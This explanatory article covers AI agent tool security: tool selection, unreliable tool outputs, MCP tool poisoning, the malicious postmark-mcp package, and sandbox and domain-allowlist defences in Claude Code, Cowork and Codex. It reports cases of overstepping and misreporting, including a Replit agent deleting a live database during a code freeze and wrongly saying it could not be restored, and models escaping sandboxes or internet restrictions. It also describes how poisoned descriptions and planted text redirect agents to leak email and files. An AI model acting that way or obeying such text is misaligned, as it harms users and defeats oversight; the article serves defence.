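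The company looked at which tools the agent used and how well it performed, and kept 13. These cover viewing a project's structure, reading and editing files, searching, and running commands in a terminal. It sorted the other built-in tools into four groups, such as tools for testing and tools for web pages. The model sees the groups and can open one if it needs a tool from it.

GitHub tested the shorter tool list on programming benchmarks, including SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success rates rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. In a live comparison between users with the old and new lists, complete responses arrived an average of 400 milliseconds sooner with the new list. These are GitHub's own figures, and its post doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error, so a gain of two points could be partly luck.

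GitHub also changed how the agent finds tools outside the core list. Software turns the user's request and the tool descriptions into vectors, much as a RAG retriever does with questions and passages, and shows the model the closest matches in advance. In GitHub's benchmarks, the tool the model needed was already visible 94.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% when a language model made the selection and 69.0% with a fixed list. GitHub gives the improvement over the fixed list as 27.5 points, but the figures differ by 25.5. In live use, the share rose from 19% to 72%, though that compares the regular version of VS Code with the preview version, whose users may well work differently.

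GitHub shortened the list of tools that the model reads, but it didn't remove any permissions. The agent can still open a group and use anything in it, and the 13 core tools include the terminal, through which it can delete files or run other programs. An allowlist meant for security has to limit what the agent can do.

Accuracy also depends on more than the number of tools. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how the company replaced its code-reviewing agent's specialised tools with ones it already used elsewhere. The reviews got worse, and they improved only when GitHub changed the workflow around the tools.

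### Loading tools when the task calls for them

Anthropic's tool search goes further than grouping. The developer describes every tool but marks most as deferred. At the start, the prompt includes only a search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens, and perhaps a few tools the model uses constantly. When the model needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions, and the software adds the three to five best matches to the prompt.

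Anthropic, which sells the tool search feature, reports that in its internal tests with large tool libraries, the feature raised accuracy from 49% to 74% with Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% with Opus 4.5. The newer model gained much less because it already handled the full list better. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool*, Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 tools, and adding a search step is less useful when there are fewer than ten.

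Evidence from outside the companies is thinner. Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, tested a retriever that ranks MCP servers by how well their descriptions fit the task and shows the model only the best match. On web-search tasks, Alibaba's model Qwen-max selected the right server 43.13% of the time with the retriever, 18.20% when simple keyword matching narrowed the list, and 13.62% with all the descriptions in its prompt. The retriever more than tripled accuracy compared with the full list, but the model still failed to select the right server more than half the time. The paper describes 20 trials per method, which can only produce multiples of 5%, so these percentages must come from additional runs that it doesn't explain.

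Gan and Sun also varied the number of candidate servers from 1 to 11,100. The success rate was above 90% with fewer than about 30 candidates, but most attempts failed beyond about 100. They attribute the decline to the retriever, which loses precision as more descriptions overlap. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much better result for a similar method. With 121 tools, the retriever included a right one among its top three 97.1% of the time. But this measures only whether the model was offered a right tool, not whether it chose that tool and filled in the arguments correctly.

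If a search doesn't find the right tool, the agent can search again, whereas AgentDojo's tool filter fixes the list at the start. But tool search gives up the filter's protection, because text planted in an email can prompt the agent to look for a payment tool, and the search will find it. An operator who wants both accuracy and security can apply the allowlist first and let the agent search only the allowed tools.

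### A broken calculator

An agent that calls the right tool with the right arguments can still get a false result. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied this with a broken calculator. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave each to five language models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere, together with the calculator's supposed output. To imitate a fault, they changed a digit in the correct answer, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The prompt contained no hint that the calculator could be wrong.

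| Model | Best accuracy without a calculator | With a working calculator | With a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than it could with no calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. A short warning that the tool can be wrong helped a lot in some cases. For GPT-3.5, when it also reasoned step by step, the warning raised accuracy from 46% to 81%.

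In another version, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. How often they rejected a wrong answer depended much more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on the size of the numerical error. A model that judges this way can easily miss a single changed digit that shifts a total by thousands.

### Wrong values and newer models

The models in that experiment are now several generations old, but newer ones also rely too much on their tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 with a search tool that returned corrupted answers. On questions they had answered correctly without any tool, these models adopted the corrupted answer 33% to 40% of the time. The ideal rate probably isn't zero, because people give a model a search tool to correct what it remembers.

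Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten models on online-shopping work, where a model usually couldn't know the answer itself. They took records of nine of a company's automated workflows, stopped them at 167 points and had each model finish the job. They prepared every stopping point with the correct value, with an obvious failure, and with a plausible wrong value, such as a tool describing someone who mainly watches local football as interested in "blockchain".

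The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when tools returned correct values, 51% to 56% when tools failed obviously, and only 28% to 40% when tools returned wrong values. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks with wrong values, but even its success rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Zhang and colleagues wrote the tasks so that the answer would depend on the altered value. Their results therefore show how much a wrong value lowers the success rate in such tasks, but not how often tools fail or return wrong values.

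The models noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of runs. Calling the original tool again would have returned the correct value. When models noticed a problem and called the tool again, they succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% when they noticed but didn't call it again. The researchers then told three of the models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable. These three noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates improved only modestly, and Opus 4.8's didn't improve at all.

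*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a similar result with smaller or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an error message, and in 58.8% when it was a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so some of that 58.8% may be general suspicion rather than detection.

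Models that reason at length before acting noticed 9.3 points fewer faults than similar models that don't. Asking two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference, although a warning had worked well for Sun and colleagues. Kraishan suggests that models find it easier to judge a single result on request than to spot an error in the middle of a longer job.

### Checks for wrong values and stale values

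Telling the model to be careful achieves little, so operators need checks in the software around it. Which check works depends on how the tool fails. Suppose the handbook assistant also has a tool that looks up an employee's remaining leave, and the correct answer is 12 days.

If the tool returns an error message, ordinary software can recognise it and retry, switch to another tool or tell the employee that the balance is unavailable.

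If the tool returns 21, there is no such signal. A range check would reject impossible balances such as −3 or 400, but 21 is plausible. Recomputation would catch the error if the underlying records are right, because subtracting the days she has taken from her yearly entitlement gives 12. A second tool that gets the balance from another source would also return a different number, but someone would still have to find out which tool was wrong.

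*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested automatic checks on faults copied from real incidents. The checks caught 25 of the 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of the 27 in plausible text. A company can therefore check a leave balance much more easily than a paragraph about leave policy. The checks didn't help agents complete more tasks. In roughly a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace a corrupted value, it spread to later steps. About two thirds of those runs still passed the test for task completion, so an operator who monitors only task completion would miss the errors in them.

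A tool that the operator approved can return wrong results because of a fault elsewhere in the chain between the agent and the data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, argues that the whole chain needs examining, including the wrapper code that passes on the agent's calls and the outside service that receives them.

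A stale value is one that used to be right. If the employee had 15 days left until she took three last week, a saved copy of her record may still give 15. The number passes the range check, and recomputing from equally old records gives 15 again. Zhang and colleagues left stale values out of their benchmark because an agent can't recognise one without dates or earlier evidence. The useful check is when the tool last refreshed the data. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) explains that the acceptable age depends on the data, since share prices may need refreshing within seconds while a list of UN members can usually wait a year. *ChurnBench* (2026) recommends recording when each item was last refreshed and matching its refresh schedule to how fast it changes.

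Current search products don't always make this check possible. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) asked AI search products for numbers that only increase, such as the height of the Ethereum blockchain, and dated each answer using its own log. Some of Google's answers were up to about 60 hours old, and the product gave them after its fetching tool had reported an error. Anthropic's documentation warns that its fetching tool can return an old saved copy. Ordinary web pages change unpredictably, so without a fetch time or a reliable error report, an outsider can't confidently tell a stale answer from a wrong one.

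### Two tools that share a database

A second tool is a good check only if it doesn't make the same errors as the first. Suppose two tools each return a wrong leave balance 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 lookups. Even then, they will often return different wrong numbers, so comparing them reveals the error.

Now suppose both tools read the same leave database. Let s be the probability that the database entry is wrong, and e the probability that a tool makes an error of its own when the entry is right. The probability that both results are wrong is then

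s + (1 − s) × e²

With s = 0.04 and e = 0.01, each tool is still wrong about 5% of the time. But the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.04, or about once in 25 lookups. That is 16 times as often as with independent tools. When the database is wrong, both tools return the same wrong number, so comparing them seems to confirm it. Adding a third tool that reads the same database would hardly help.

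Calling the same tool twice worked in the shopping tests because the fault occurred only once. For faults that persist, Zhang and colleagues suggest consulting independent sources, using a different tool or having a person check the result.

### The Replit database deletion

Errors do more damage when the agent can delete things. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using an agent made by Replit, a company whose product writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted a live database containing records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin described the incident on the social network X.

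In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. A model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the agent accepted the unexpected empty results as correct and acted on them. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to when he tried.

There was no attacker, and the agent used a tool it was supposed to have. An agent that builds an application has to be able to change the application's database, so removing the database tool would have made it useless for the job. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the database ran the command because the agent's account had permission to run it.

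With narrower permissions, the agent would have worked on a development copy of the database and had read-only access to the live one. The same command would then have wiped the copy or produced an error message, whether or not the agent's assumptions about the data were correct. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced soon afterwards that the company would separate development and live databases automatically, and promised a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

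Rules on arguments, like Progent's, could also have held any command that deletes data until Lemkin approved it. A read-only account is a stronger control because the database enforces it even if the agent hides the command in a script. With a read-only account, though, a person or a separate program with its own checks has to apply each finished change to the live database.

Lemkin also complained that the agent had filled a database with thousands of invented people. Permissions would not have prevented this, since an agent that builds software needs to be able to write test data.

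## Approved tools that change: servers using the Model Context Protocol

Operators rarely write all of an agent's tools. Many come from MCP servers, which other companies or individual developers maintain and can change at any time. An operator approves a server as it is at the time, but the allowlist keeps admitting it under the same name, whatever changes its maintainer makes later.

### How an agent gets its tool list

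Some MCP servers are programs that the agent's software launches on the user's own computer. Others run on somebody else's computer, and the agent reaches them over the internet. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes how the agent's software gets a server's list of tools. The software sends the server a "tools/list" request, and the server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the tool's arguments and can include a description of each one. The software then copies these descriptions into the model's prompt.

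The protocol doesn't limit the length or content of tool descriptions. The model reads every description before it calls any tool, so a server can influence the agent even if the agent never uses that server's tools.

Suppose the company connects its handbook assistant to a server that converts currencies. The currency tool's description includes an instruction to send every email to an outside address for archiving. The next time an employee asks the assistant to send an email, the model may use that address. The currency tool never runs, and the log shows only a call to the company's own email tool.

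Hostile tool descriptions also weaken some of the defences tested on AgentDojo. The tool filter, Progent and ToolFence all have a model set permissions based on the user's request and the tool descriptions. If an attacker wrote one of those descriptions, the attacker's text is in the prompt when the model decides what to permit.

### Four ways an approved server can become harmful

A tool's description may contain hostile text from the start, and the operator may approve it without noticing. Invariant Labs, a security company, named this attack "tool poisoning" in April 2025 and demonstrated it in Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. Even a careful reader can miss the hostile text because attackers can write it in invisible characters, as *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out.

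A harmless description may also change after the operator approves it. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull", according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). MCP has no built-in way to tie an approval to one version of a description, so a server can pass an audit and behave differently the next day.

Developers usually distribute local servers as packages through public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. If a package is compromised, a new version can contain malicious code while the tool description given to the model stays the same.

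Finally, the owner of a remote server may abandon it and let its domain expire. Anyone can then register the domain and receive requests from every agent that still has the old address in its settings.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. According to The Hacker News (2025), it offers an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send messages, use templates and track campaigns. In September 2025, a developer outside the company copied this code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The copy sent email for the people who installed it, as they had approved it to do.

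Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, counted 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing message. Such messages can include invoices, internal memos and password resets.

By Koi's account, the server itself added the extra recipient after receiving the model's request. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* instead describes the new line as telling agents to add the copy. In Koi's account, if the model requested an email to Alice, the server sent it and correctly reported doing so. A rule on arguments, like Progent's, would have allowed the call because Alice was the right recipient. A policy check between the model and the tool can't detect what the tool does after it receives the request.

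Koi found the change with a scanner that looks for suspicious differences in behaviour between versions of a package. Koi sells this service, and its account is partly an advertisement. The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept sending him the users' email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

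Nobody has established how many people it affected. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that 20% were in active use. It assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Paubox, which sells email security, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. Download counts can include repeat installations, automated installations and downloads of clean versions, so the number of affected organisations may be far below 300.

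Koi also describes users coming to trust the tool over months. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. The download figures fit this date better, since 1,643 downloads is little more than a week's worth at the rate Koi reports. If ThaiCERT is right, the users' main mistake was installing an unofficial copy.

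### How often models follow hostile descriptions

Postmark-mcp worked without deceiving the model, whereas a hostile tool description works only if the model follows it. Models vary greatly in how often they follow such descriptions.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built 1,348 tests from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to the list and gave the model an ordinary request. They counted the attack as successful if the model tried to carry out the hidden instruction with one of the server's legitimate tools.

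Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed one argument of a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the hidden text, and every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these as failed attacks because such a call is easier to notice, although the description still manipulated the model.

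More capable models were often more vulnerable. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b followed the hidden instructions 58.5% of the time with step-by-step reasoning on and 23.7% of the time with it off. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more capable models being better at following instructions.

That pattern doesn't hold for the strongest models of 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. They actually ran the tools and set up a server to receive any stolen data. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 tests, and in 223 it explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

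The 22.9% includes attacks that weren't shown to leak a secret. For about two thirds of the successful attacks, the only evidence is that the agent issued the call the attacker wanted. The researchers' server received a secret in 12.1% of the successful attacks, or just under 3% of all tests. Some of the attacks used tool results or other parts of the protocol instead of descriptions. Every model faced the same 45 attacks, so Fable 5's low rate doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who kept rewriting the text until it worked.

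The choice of framework made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time on nine of the 12 frameworks, a spread that chance could explain, and none of the 12 had a deliberate defence against poisoned tools. Pydantic AI did somewhat better, with 16.6% of attacks succeeding, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happens to stop a hostile tool from posing as a legitimate one. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious wording. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

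### OX Security's survey and the "always allow" test

In October 2026, OX Security, which sells software security products, published a survey of 15,465 public listings of MCP servers. Its research lead summarised the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). He says the survey covered five registries, although Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* names only three. Many listings shared a host, and the survey found 5,095 distinct hostnames.

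About 2.3% of these hostnames, or roughly 117, no longer led to any server. Most of them are only a nuisance, because calls to them fail. But six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the buyer would take over the identity of a server that somebody may once have approved. OX counted listings, not the agents that still use them, so the six addresses may receive no requests.

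OX also found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, and that 0.45% led to personal computers through services that make a home machine reachable from the internet. A server's location matters to a company that has to keep its data in certain countries, because MCP has no way to express that requirement and the owner can move the server after the company has approved it.

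The same research included a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A malicious server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file named ".env", where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied, in OX's paraphrase, that this is how "always allow" is documented to work, and that a model's ability to notice malicious content is not a security boundary.

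A newer model might have refused to make the call, since some resist poisoned descriptions well, but the permission would still have allowed it. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing an earlier check applies to this test, because the user had judged one file and the software applied his answer to others. A permission limited to the first file would have triggered a second approval prompt.

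### What each remedy stops

Pinning a package to one version protects the operator if somebody compromises a later version. For example, an operator who installs version 1.0.15 stays on it until someone has reviewed a newer one. This would have protected people who already had a clean copy of postmark-mcp, but anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning doesn't help with remote servers, because their owners decide what code runs on them.

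A server pinned to one version also keeps that version's flaws. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that Glow Labs examined sessions in which programming agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the package's name from its training data. One of these servers, which lets an agent control a web browser, has a flaw that allows an attacker to run any command on the machine through planted text. Its maintainers archived it in May 2025 and will not repair it. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Operators therefore need to review pinned versions regularly and stop agents from installing servers on their own.

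Hashes can detect descriptions that change after approval. When the operator approves a server, the agent's software computes and saves a hash of all the tool names, descriptions and schemas. Each time the server sends its tool list, the software computes the hash again, and if the two differ, it withholds the tools until someone approves the new text. This works for remote servers too. It doesn't catch a description that was already hostile at approval, or a malicious change to a package like postmark-mcp, whose code can change while its descriptions stay the same. The new owner of an expired domain could also get past the check by copying the old descriptions exactly.

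How well renewed approval works depends on how much attention people give it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. Maintainers often reword tool descriptions for good reasons, so most requests for renewed approval would be false alarms. Software could make the requests easier to judge by showing only the words that changed, including any invisible characters.

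A digital signature on a package proves who published it. An operator who required Postmark's signature would have rejected the copy on npm. Accepting any valid signature would not have been enough, since the developer could have signed the package in his own name. Signatures also fail when a genuine publisher turns malicious or loses control of the signing key. For a remote server, an operator could tie the approval to a key that the owner holds instead of to the address. Someone who bought the expired domain could easily get the ordinary certificate that browsers check, but wouldn't have that key.

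Curated registries can keep out hostile descriptions and malicious packages if somebody inspects the submissions. There are many registries, and *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) lists six, including npm. Inspection seems to be rare. OX Security reports that it submitted a malicious test server to 11 registries, that nine accepted it without any review, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. OX advises people to install servers only from verified sources like that registry.

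A directory listing doesn't show that a server is safe, even when the directory reviews servers first. Anthropic reviews servers before listing them in its directory but says it doesn't audit their security. A listing there shows only that the server met the directory's criteria at the time of the review, and the server may have changed since. Reading a remote server's published code doesn't settle whether the server is safe either, because the owner can run different code. When a registry removes a listing, agents that already have the server's address keep calling it.

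Isolating servers from each other limits the harm any one of them can do. If the handbook assistant uses the currency server in a separate session that has no email tool, a hostile description from that server can't redirect anyone's email. But the agent can then no longer freely combine tools from different servers, which is much of the reason for connecting them. Operators can also run each local server in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. That would stop a compromised currency converter from reading the company's files. A sandbox probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed access to the email service to work and stole messages by adding a recipient to them. A rule in the company's mail system against unknown blind-copy recipients might have caught it.

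### Who has to secure the launching of local servers

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about a risk that arises before a local server has sent any tool list. A configuration file names the command that starts the server, and the standard MCP software, which Anthropic publishes in several programming languages, runs that command. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the software will run any command. OX first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a research tool whose users could enter the command themselves. The command ran even when no MCP server started. OX later ran commands on six companies' live services, and it estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable.

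OX wanted Anthropic to make the standard software launch only commands on an allowlist, or only servers declared in a manifest. Products built on that software would have inherited the protection. The researchers argue that most developers are not security specialists, and tens of thousands of them will not each discover and fix the same problem.

Anthropic declined, telling OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers, while holding developers responsible for securing their own code. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes an agent framework, also called the behaviour expected. ARMO, another security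 company, sides with Anthropic, pointing out that many established programming tools, such as Jupyter and GNU Make, also run whatever command a configuration file names.

Anthropic's argument is sound for someone who edits the file on his own computer, since he could run the command there anyway. It is weaker when a stranger can influence the file. In the code editor Windsurf, hidden text on a web page could lead the AI assistant to change the file, and the editor then ran the new command without the user approval that Anthropic's argument depends on. Windsurf's makers could have required that approval. MCP's official guidance, as Penligent summarises it, recommends showing the user the exact command and asking for explicit approval, but this protects users only if developers follow it.

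The allowlist OX proposes would not stop every attack. Upsonic, one of the products OX lists as vulnerable, already had an allowlist of commands. It permitted npm and npx, which install and run packages, and an attacker could get around the list through the arguments to these commands. The AgentDojo filter has the same gap. A default allowlist in the standard software would still have blocked cruder attacks, and developers could have added other commands they needed. OX therefore has the better case on the default setting, though Anthropic is right that no default can secure a product that lets strangers choose what it runs.

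## Limits on where an agent may connect: Claude Code and ChatGPT

A programming agent needs a terminal to build and test the software it writes. It can use the terminal to start almost any program on the machine, and those programs can read files and open network connections. Removing the agent's email tool therefore doesn't stop it from sending data out, since a short script can send the data instead.

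Claude Code's permission rules can't fully control such scripts, as the example of the protected folder showed. The operating system can enforce firmer limits, because every program has to go through it to open a file or reach the network.

### Claude Code's two boundaries

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox limits which files commands can access and which servers they can reach. The operating system applies both limits to each command and to any program the command starts.

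By default, commands can change files only in the folder where the agent is working. The feature's documentation page, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, warns that they can still read nearly the whole computer, including the files where programmers keep login keys and passwords for cloud services. Those files stay readable unless the user knows to block access to their folders.

Sandboxed commands have no direct connection to the internet. Their requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains and refuses the rest. The list of approved domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code asks the user and adds the domain to the list if the user approves. A company can also fix the list for all its developers, and the proxy then blocks every other domain without asking the user.

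The file and network limits depend on each other. If a command could reach any server, it could read a developer's login keys and send them to a stranger. A command that could change any file could alter the system to get around the network limit. For the same reason, the sandbox stops commands from editing Claude Code's own settings files, which contain the rules.

The sandbox covers only the commands that the agent runs in the terminal. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files and calls to MCP servers follow the permission rules instead. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands anyway. This is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may propose rerunning it outside the sandbox, which normally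 requires the user's approval. Companies can turn off both behaviours, but a developer can still add to the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

### Approval fatigue and the 84% figure

Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it asked for permission before most commands and every file change. Within weeks of launching it, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue among developers, which is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows, until people approve them without reading.

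Anthropic's main evidence, the 93% approval rate, doesn't prove that users had stopped reading, because most of what a programming agent asks to do is harmless and a careful user would approve most of it too. A better test would include requests that users should refuse and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted it more often. Experienced users seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step, which works only if they can recognise trouble.

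Commands that stay inside the sandbox's boundaries need no approval. In Anthropic's own use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to see 50 a day would see eight. The remaining prompts are also more informative, because many of them are about attempts to go outside the boundaries.

The 84% figure measures only the drop in prompts. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but the figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped or missed, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Removing every prompt without adding a sandbox would give a 100% reduction. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own staff, who know the product unusually well and may work differently from its customers.

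Anthropic has since added auto mode, which also reduces prompts by having a model review each action in place of the user. The model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user asked. That miss rate would be worrying if nothing else limited the agent, so Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

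### What a hostname does not reveal

When a command requests a web page, Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname, which is the name of the server, such as github.com. Encryption hides the rest of the request from the proxy, including which page is requested, what data is sent and whose account will receive that data.

These blind spots matter most for large sites that anyone can join. A developer might approve github.com so the agent can download a library. The same approval lets the agent upload the company's code to a stranger's GitHub account, and the proxy can't distinguish the two requests. Anthropic's documentation gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out.

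Anthropic warns that a program could give an approved hostname and reach a different server, because the proxy relies on the name the program supplies. A domain can also change owners while it stays on the list, as happened with a domain on Salesforce's list in the ForcedLeak case.

Companies that need finer control can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic, so it can distinguish uploads from downloads and one account from another. But someone has to write rules for each service, and the proxy becomes a valuable target for attackers because it handles passwords and private files in readable form.

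### When data left through an approved domain

Anthropic learned from a failure in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, how much a hostname check misses. Many of Cowork's users can't judge whether a terminal command is safe, so asking them for approval would achieve little. Cowork instead runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can access little beyond the folder the user has chosen, and it can connect only to approved domains.

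One of these domains was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers reported that text planted in a user's file could make Claude send other files from the folder to the attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the list. The virtual machine and the list both worked as designed, but the design was safe only if everything sent to a trusted company went to a recipient who could also be trusted.

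Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that inspects traffic to Anthropic's service. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request made under another account fails. It has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

Anthropic used to see a domain list as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function the domain offers. The repair resembles Hardy's answer to the confused deputy problem, because the token both identifies the account and grants the right to use it.

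In another case, the planted instructions came through the user. During an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier for suspicious instructions had no sign of an attack to detect, because the request came from the person the agent was supposed to obey.

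Limits on files and connections would have worked here, since they don't depend on who gave the instruction. The agent can't leak credentials that it can't read, and it can't send them to an address that the proxy blocks. The sandbox's default settings let commands read credential files, so they would only have blocked the connection. If the user had approved the outside domain, the default settings wouldn't have blocked that either.

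Better models need these boundaries less often, but they still need them. On a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.7 followed about 0.1% of attacks at the first attempt and 5% to 6% when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. More capable models are also better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions that September.

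Anthropic's main advice to other developers is to restrict the agent's environment first and work on the model's behaviour second. It also advises them to be wary of components they have built themselves. In Anthropic's own products, the widely used software that isolates programs held up well, but the proxy it had written to check domains failed.

A boundary also has to be in place before anything runs. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before starting work there, but in three cases reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, code ran before the user had answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command in them. Claude Code now waits for the answer before reading such files. These failures weaken Anthropic's side of its dispute with OX Security, since its own product hadn't always waited for the user's approval.

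Isolation also has drawbacks. The virtual machine that contains Cowork hides its activity from the security software that companies install on their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as monitoring activity live. Cowork now runs local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit inside it and some of them need to reach other programs on the computer. The virtual machine therefore doesn't limit what those servers do, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

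### The domain lists in Codex

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, keeps network access off by default. In its cloud version, setup scripts can use the internet to install what the project needs. Codex then closes the connection and removes any passwords and keys the setup used before the agent begins. An agent that works offline and has no credentials can leak very little, but it can't look up documentation or download a package it turns out to need.

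According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users who turn the internet on can start with an empty list of domains, allow every domain, or use a preset called "Common dependencies". The preset has about 70 domains that programmers often need, so users don't have to find the right ones by trial and error.

The preset is convenient but broad. It includes github.com, which Anthropic uses as a cautionary example in its documentation, as well as google.com and azure.com. Anyone can open an account on these sites and receive data there. If allowing a domain means allowing every function it offers, as Anthropic concluded, a user who picks the preset permits far more than package downloads.

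A second setting lets users restrict Codex to the kinds of request used to read web pages and block the kinds that upload or change data. This would stop most ordinary uploads to a stranger's account. It doesn't stop every leak, because even a request to read a page sends the website text in the page's address.

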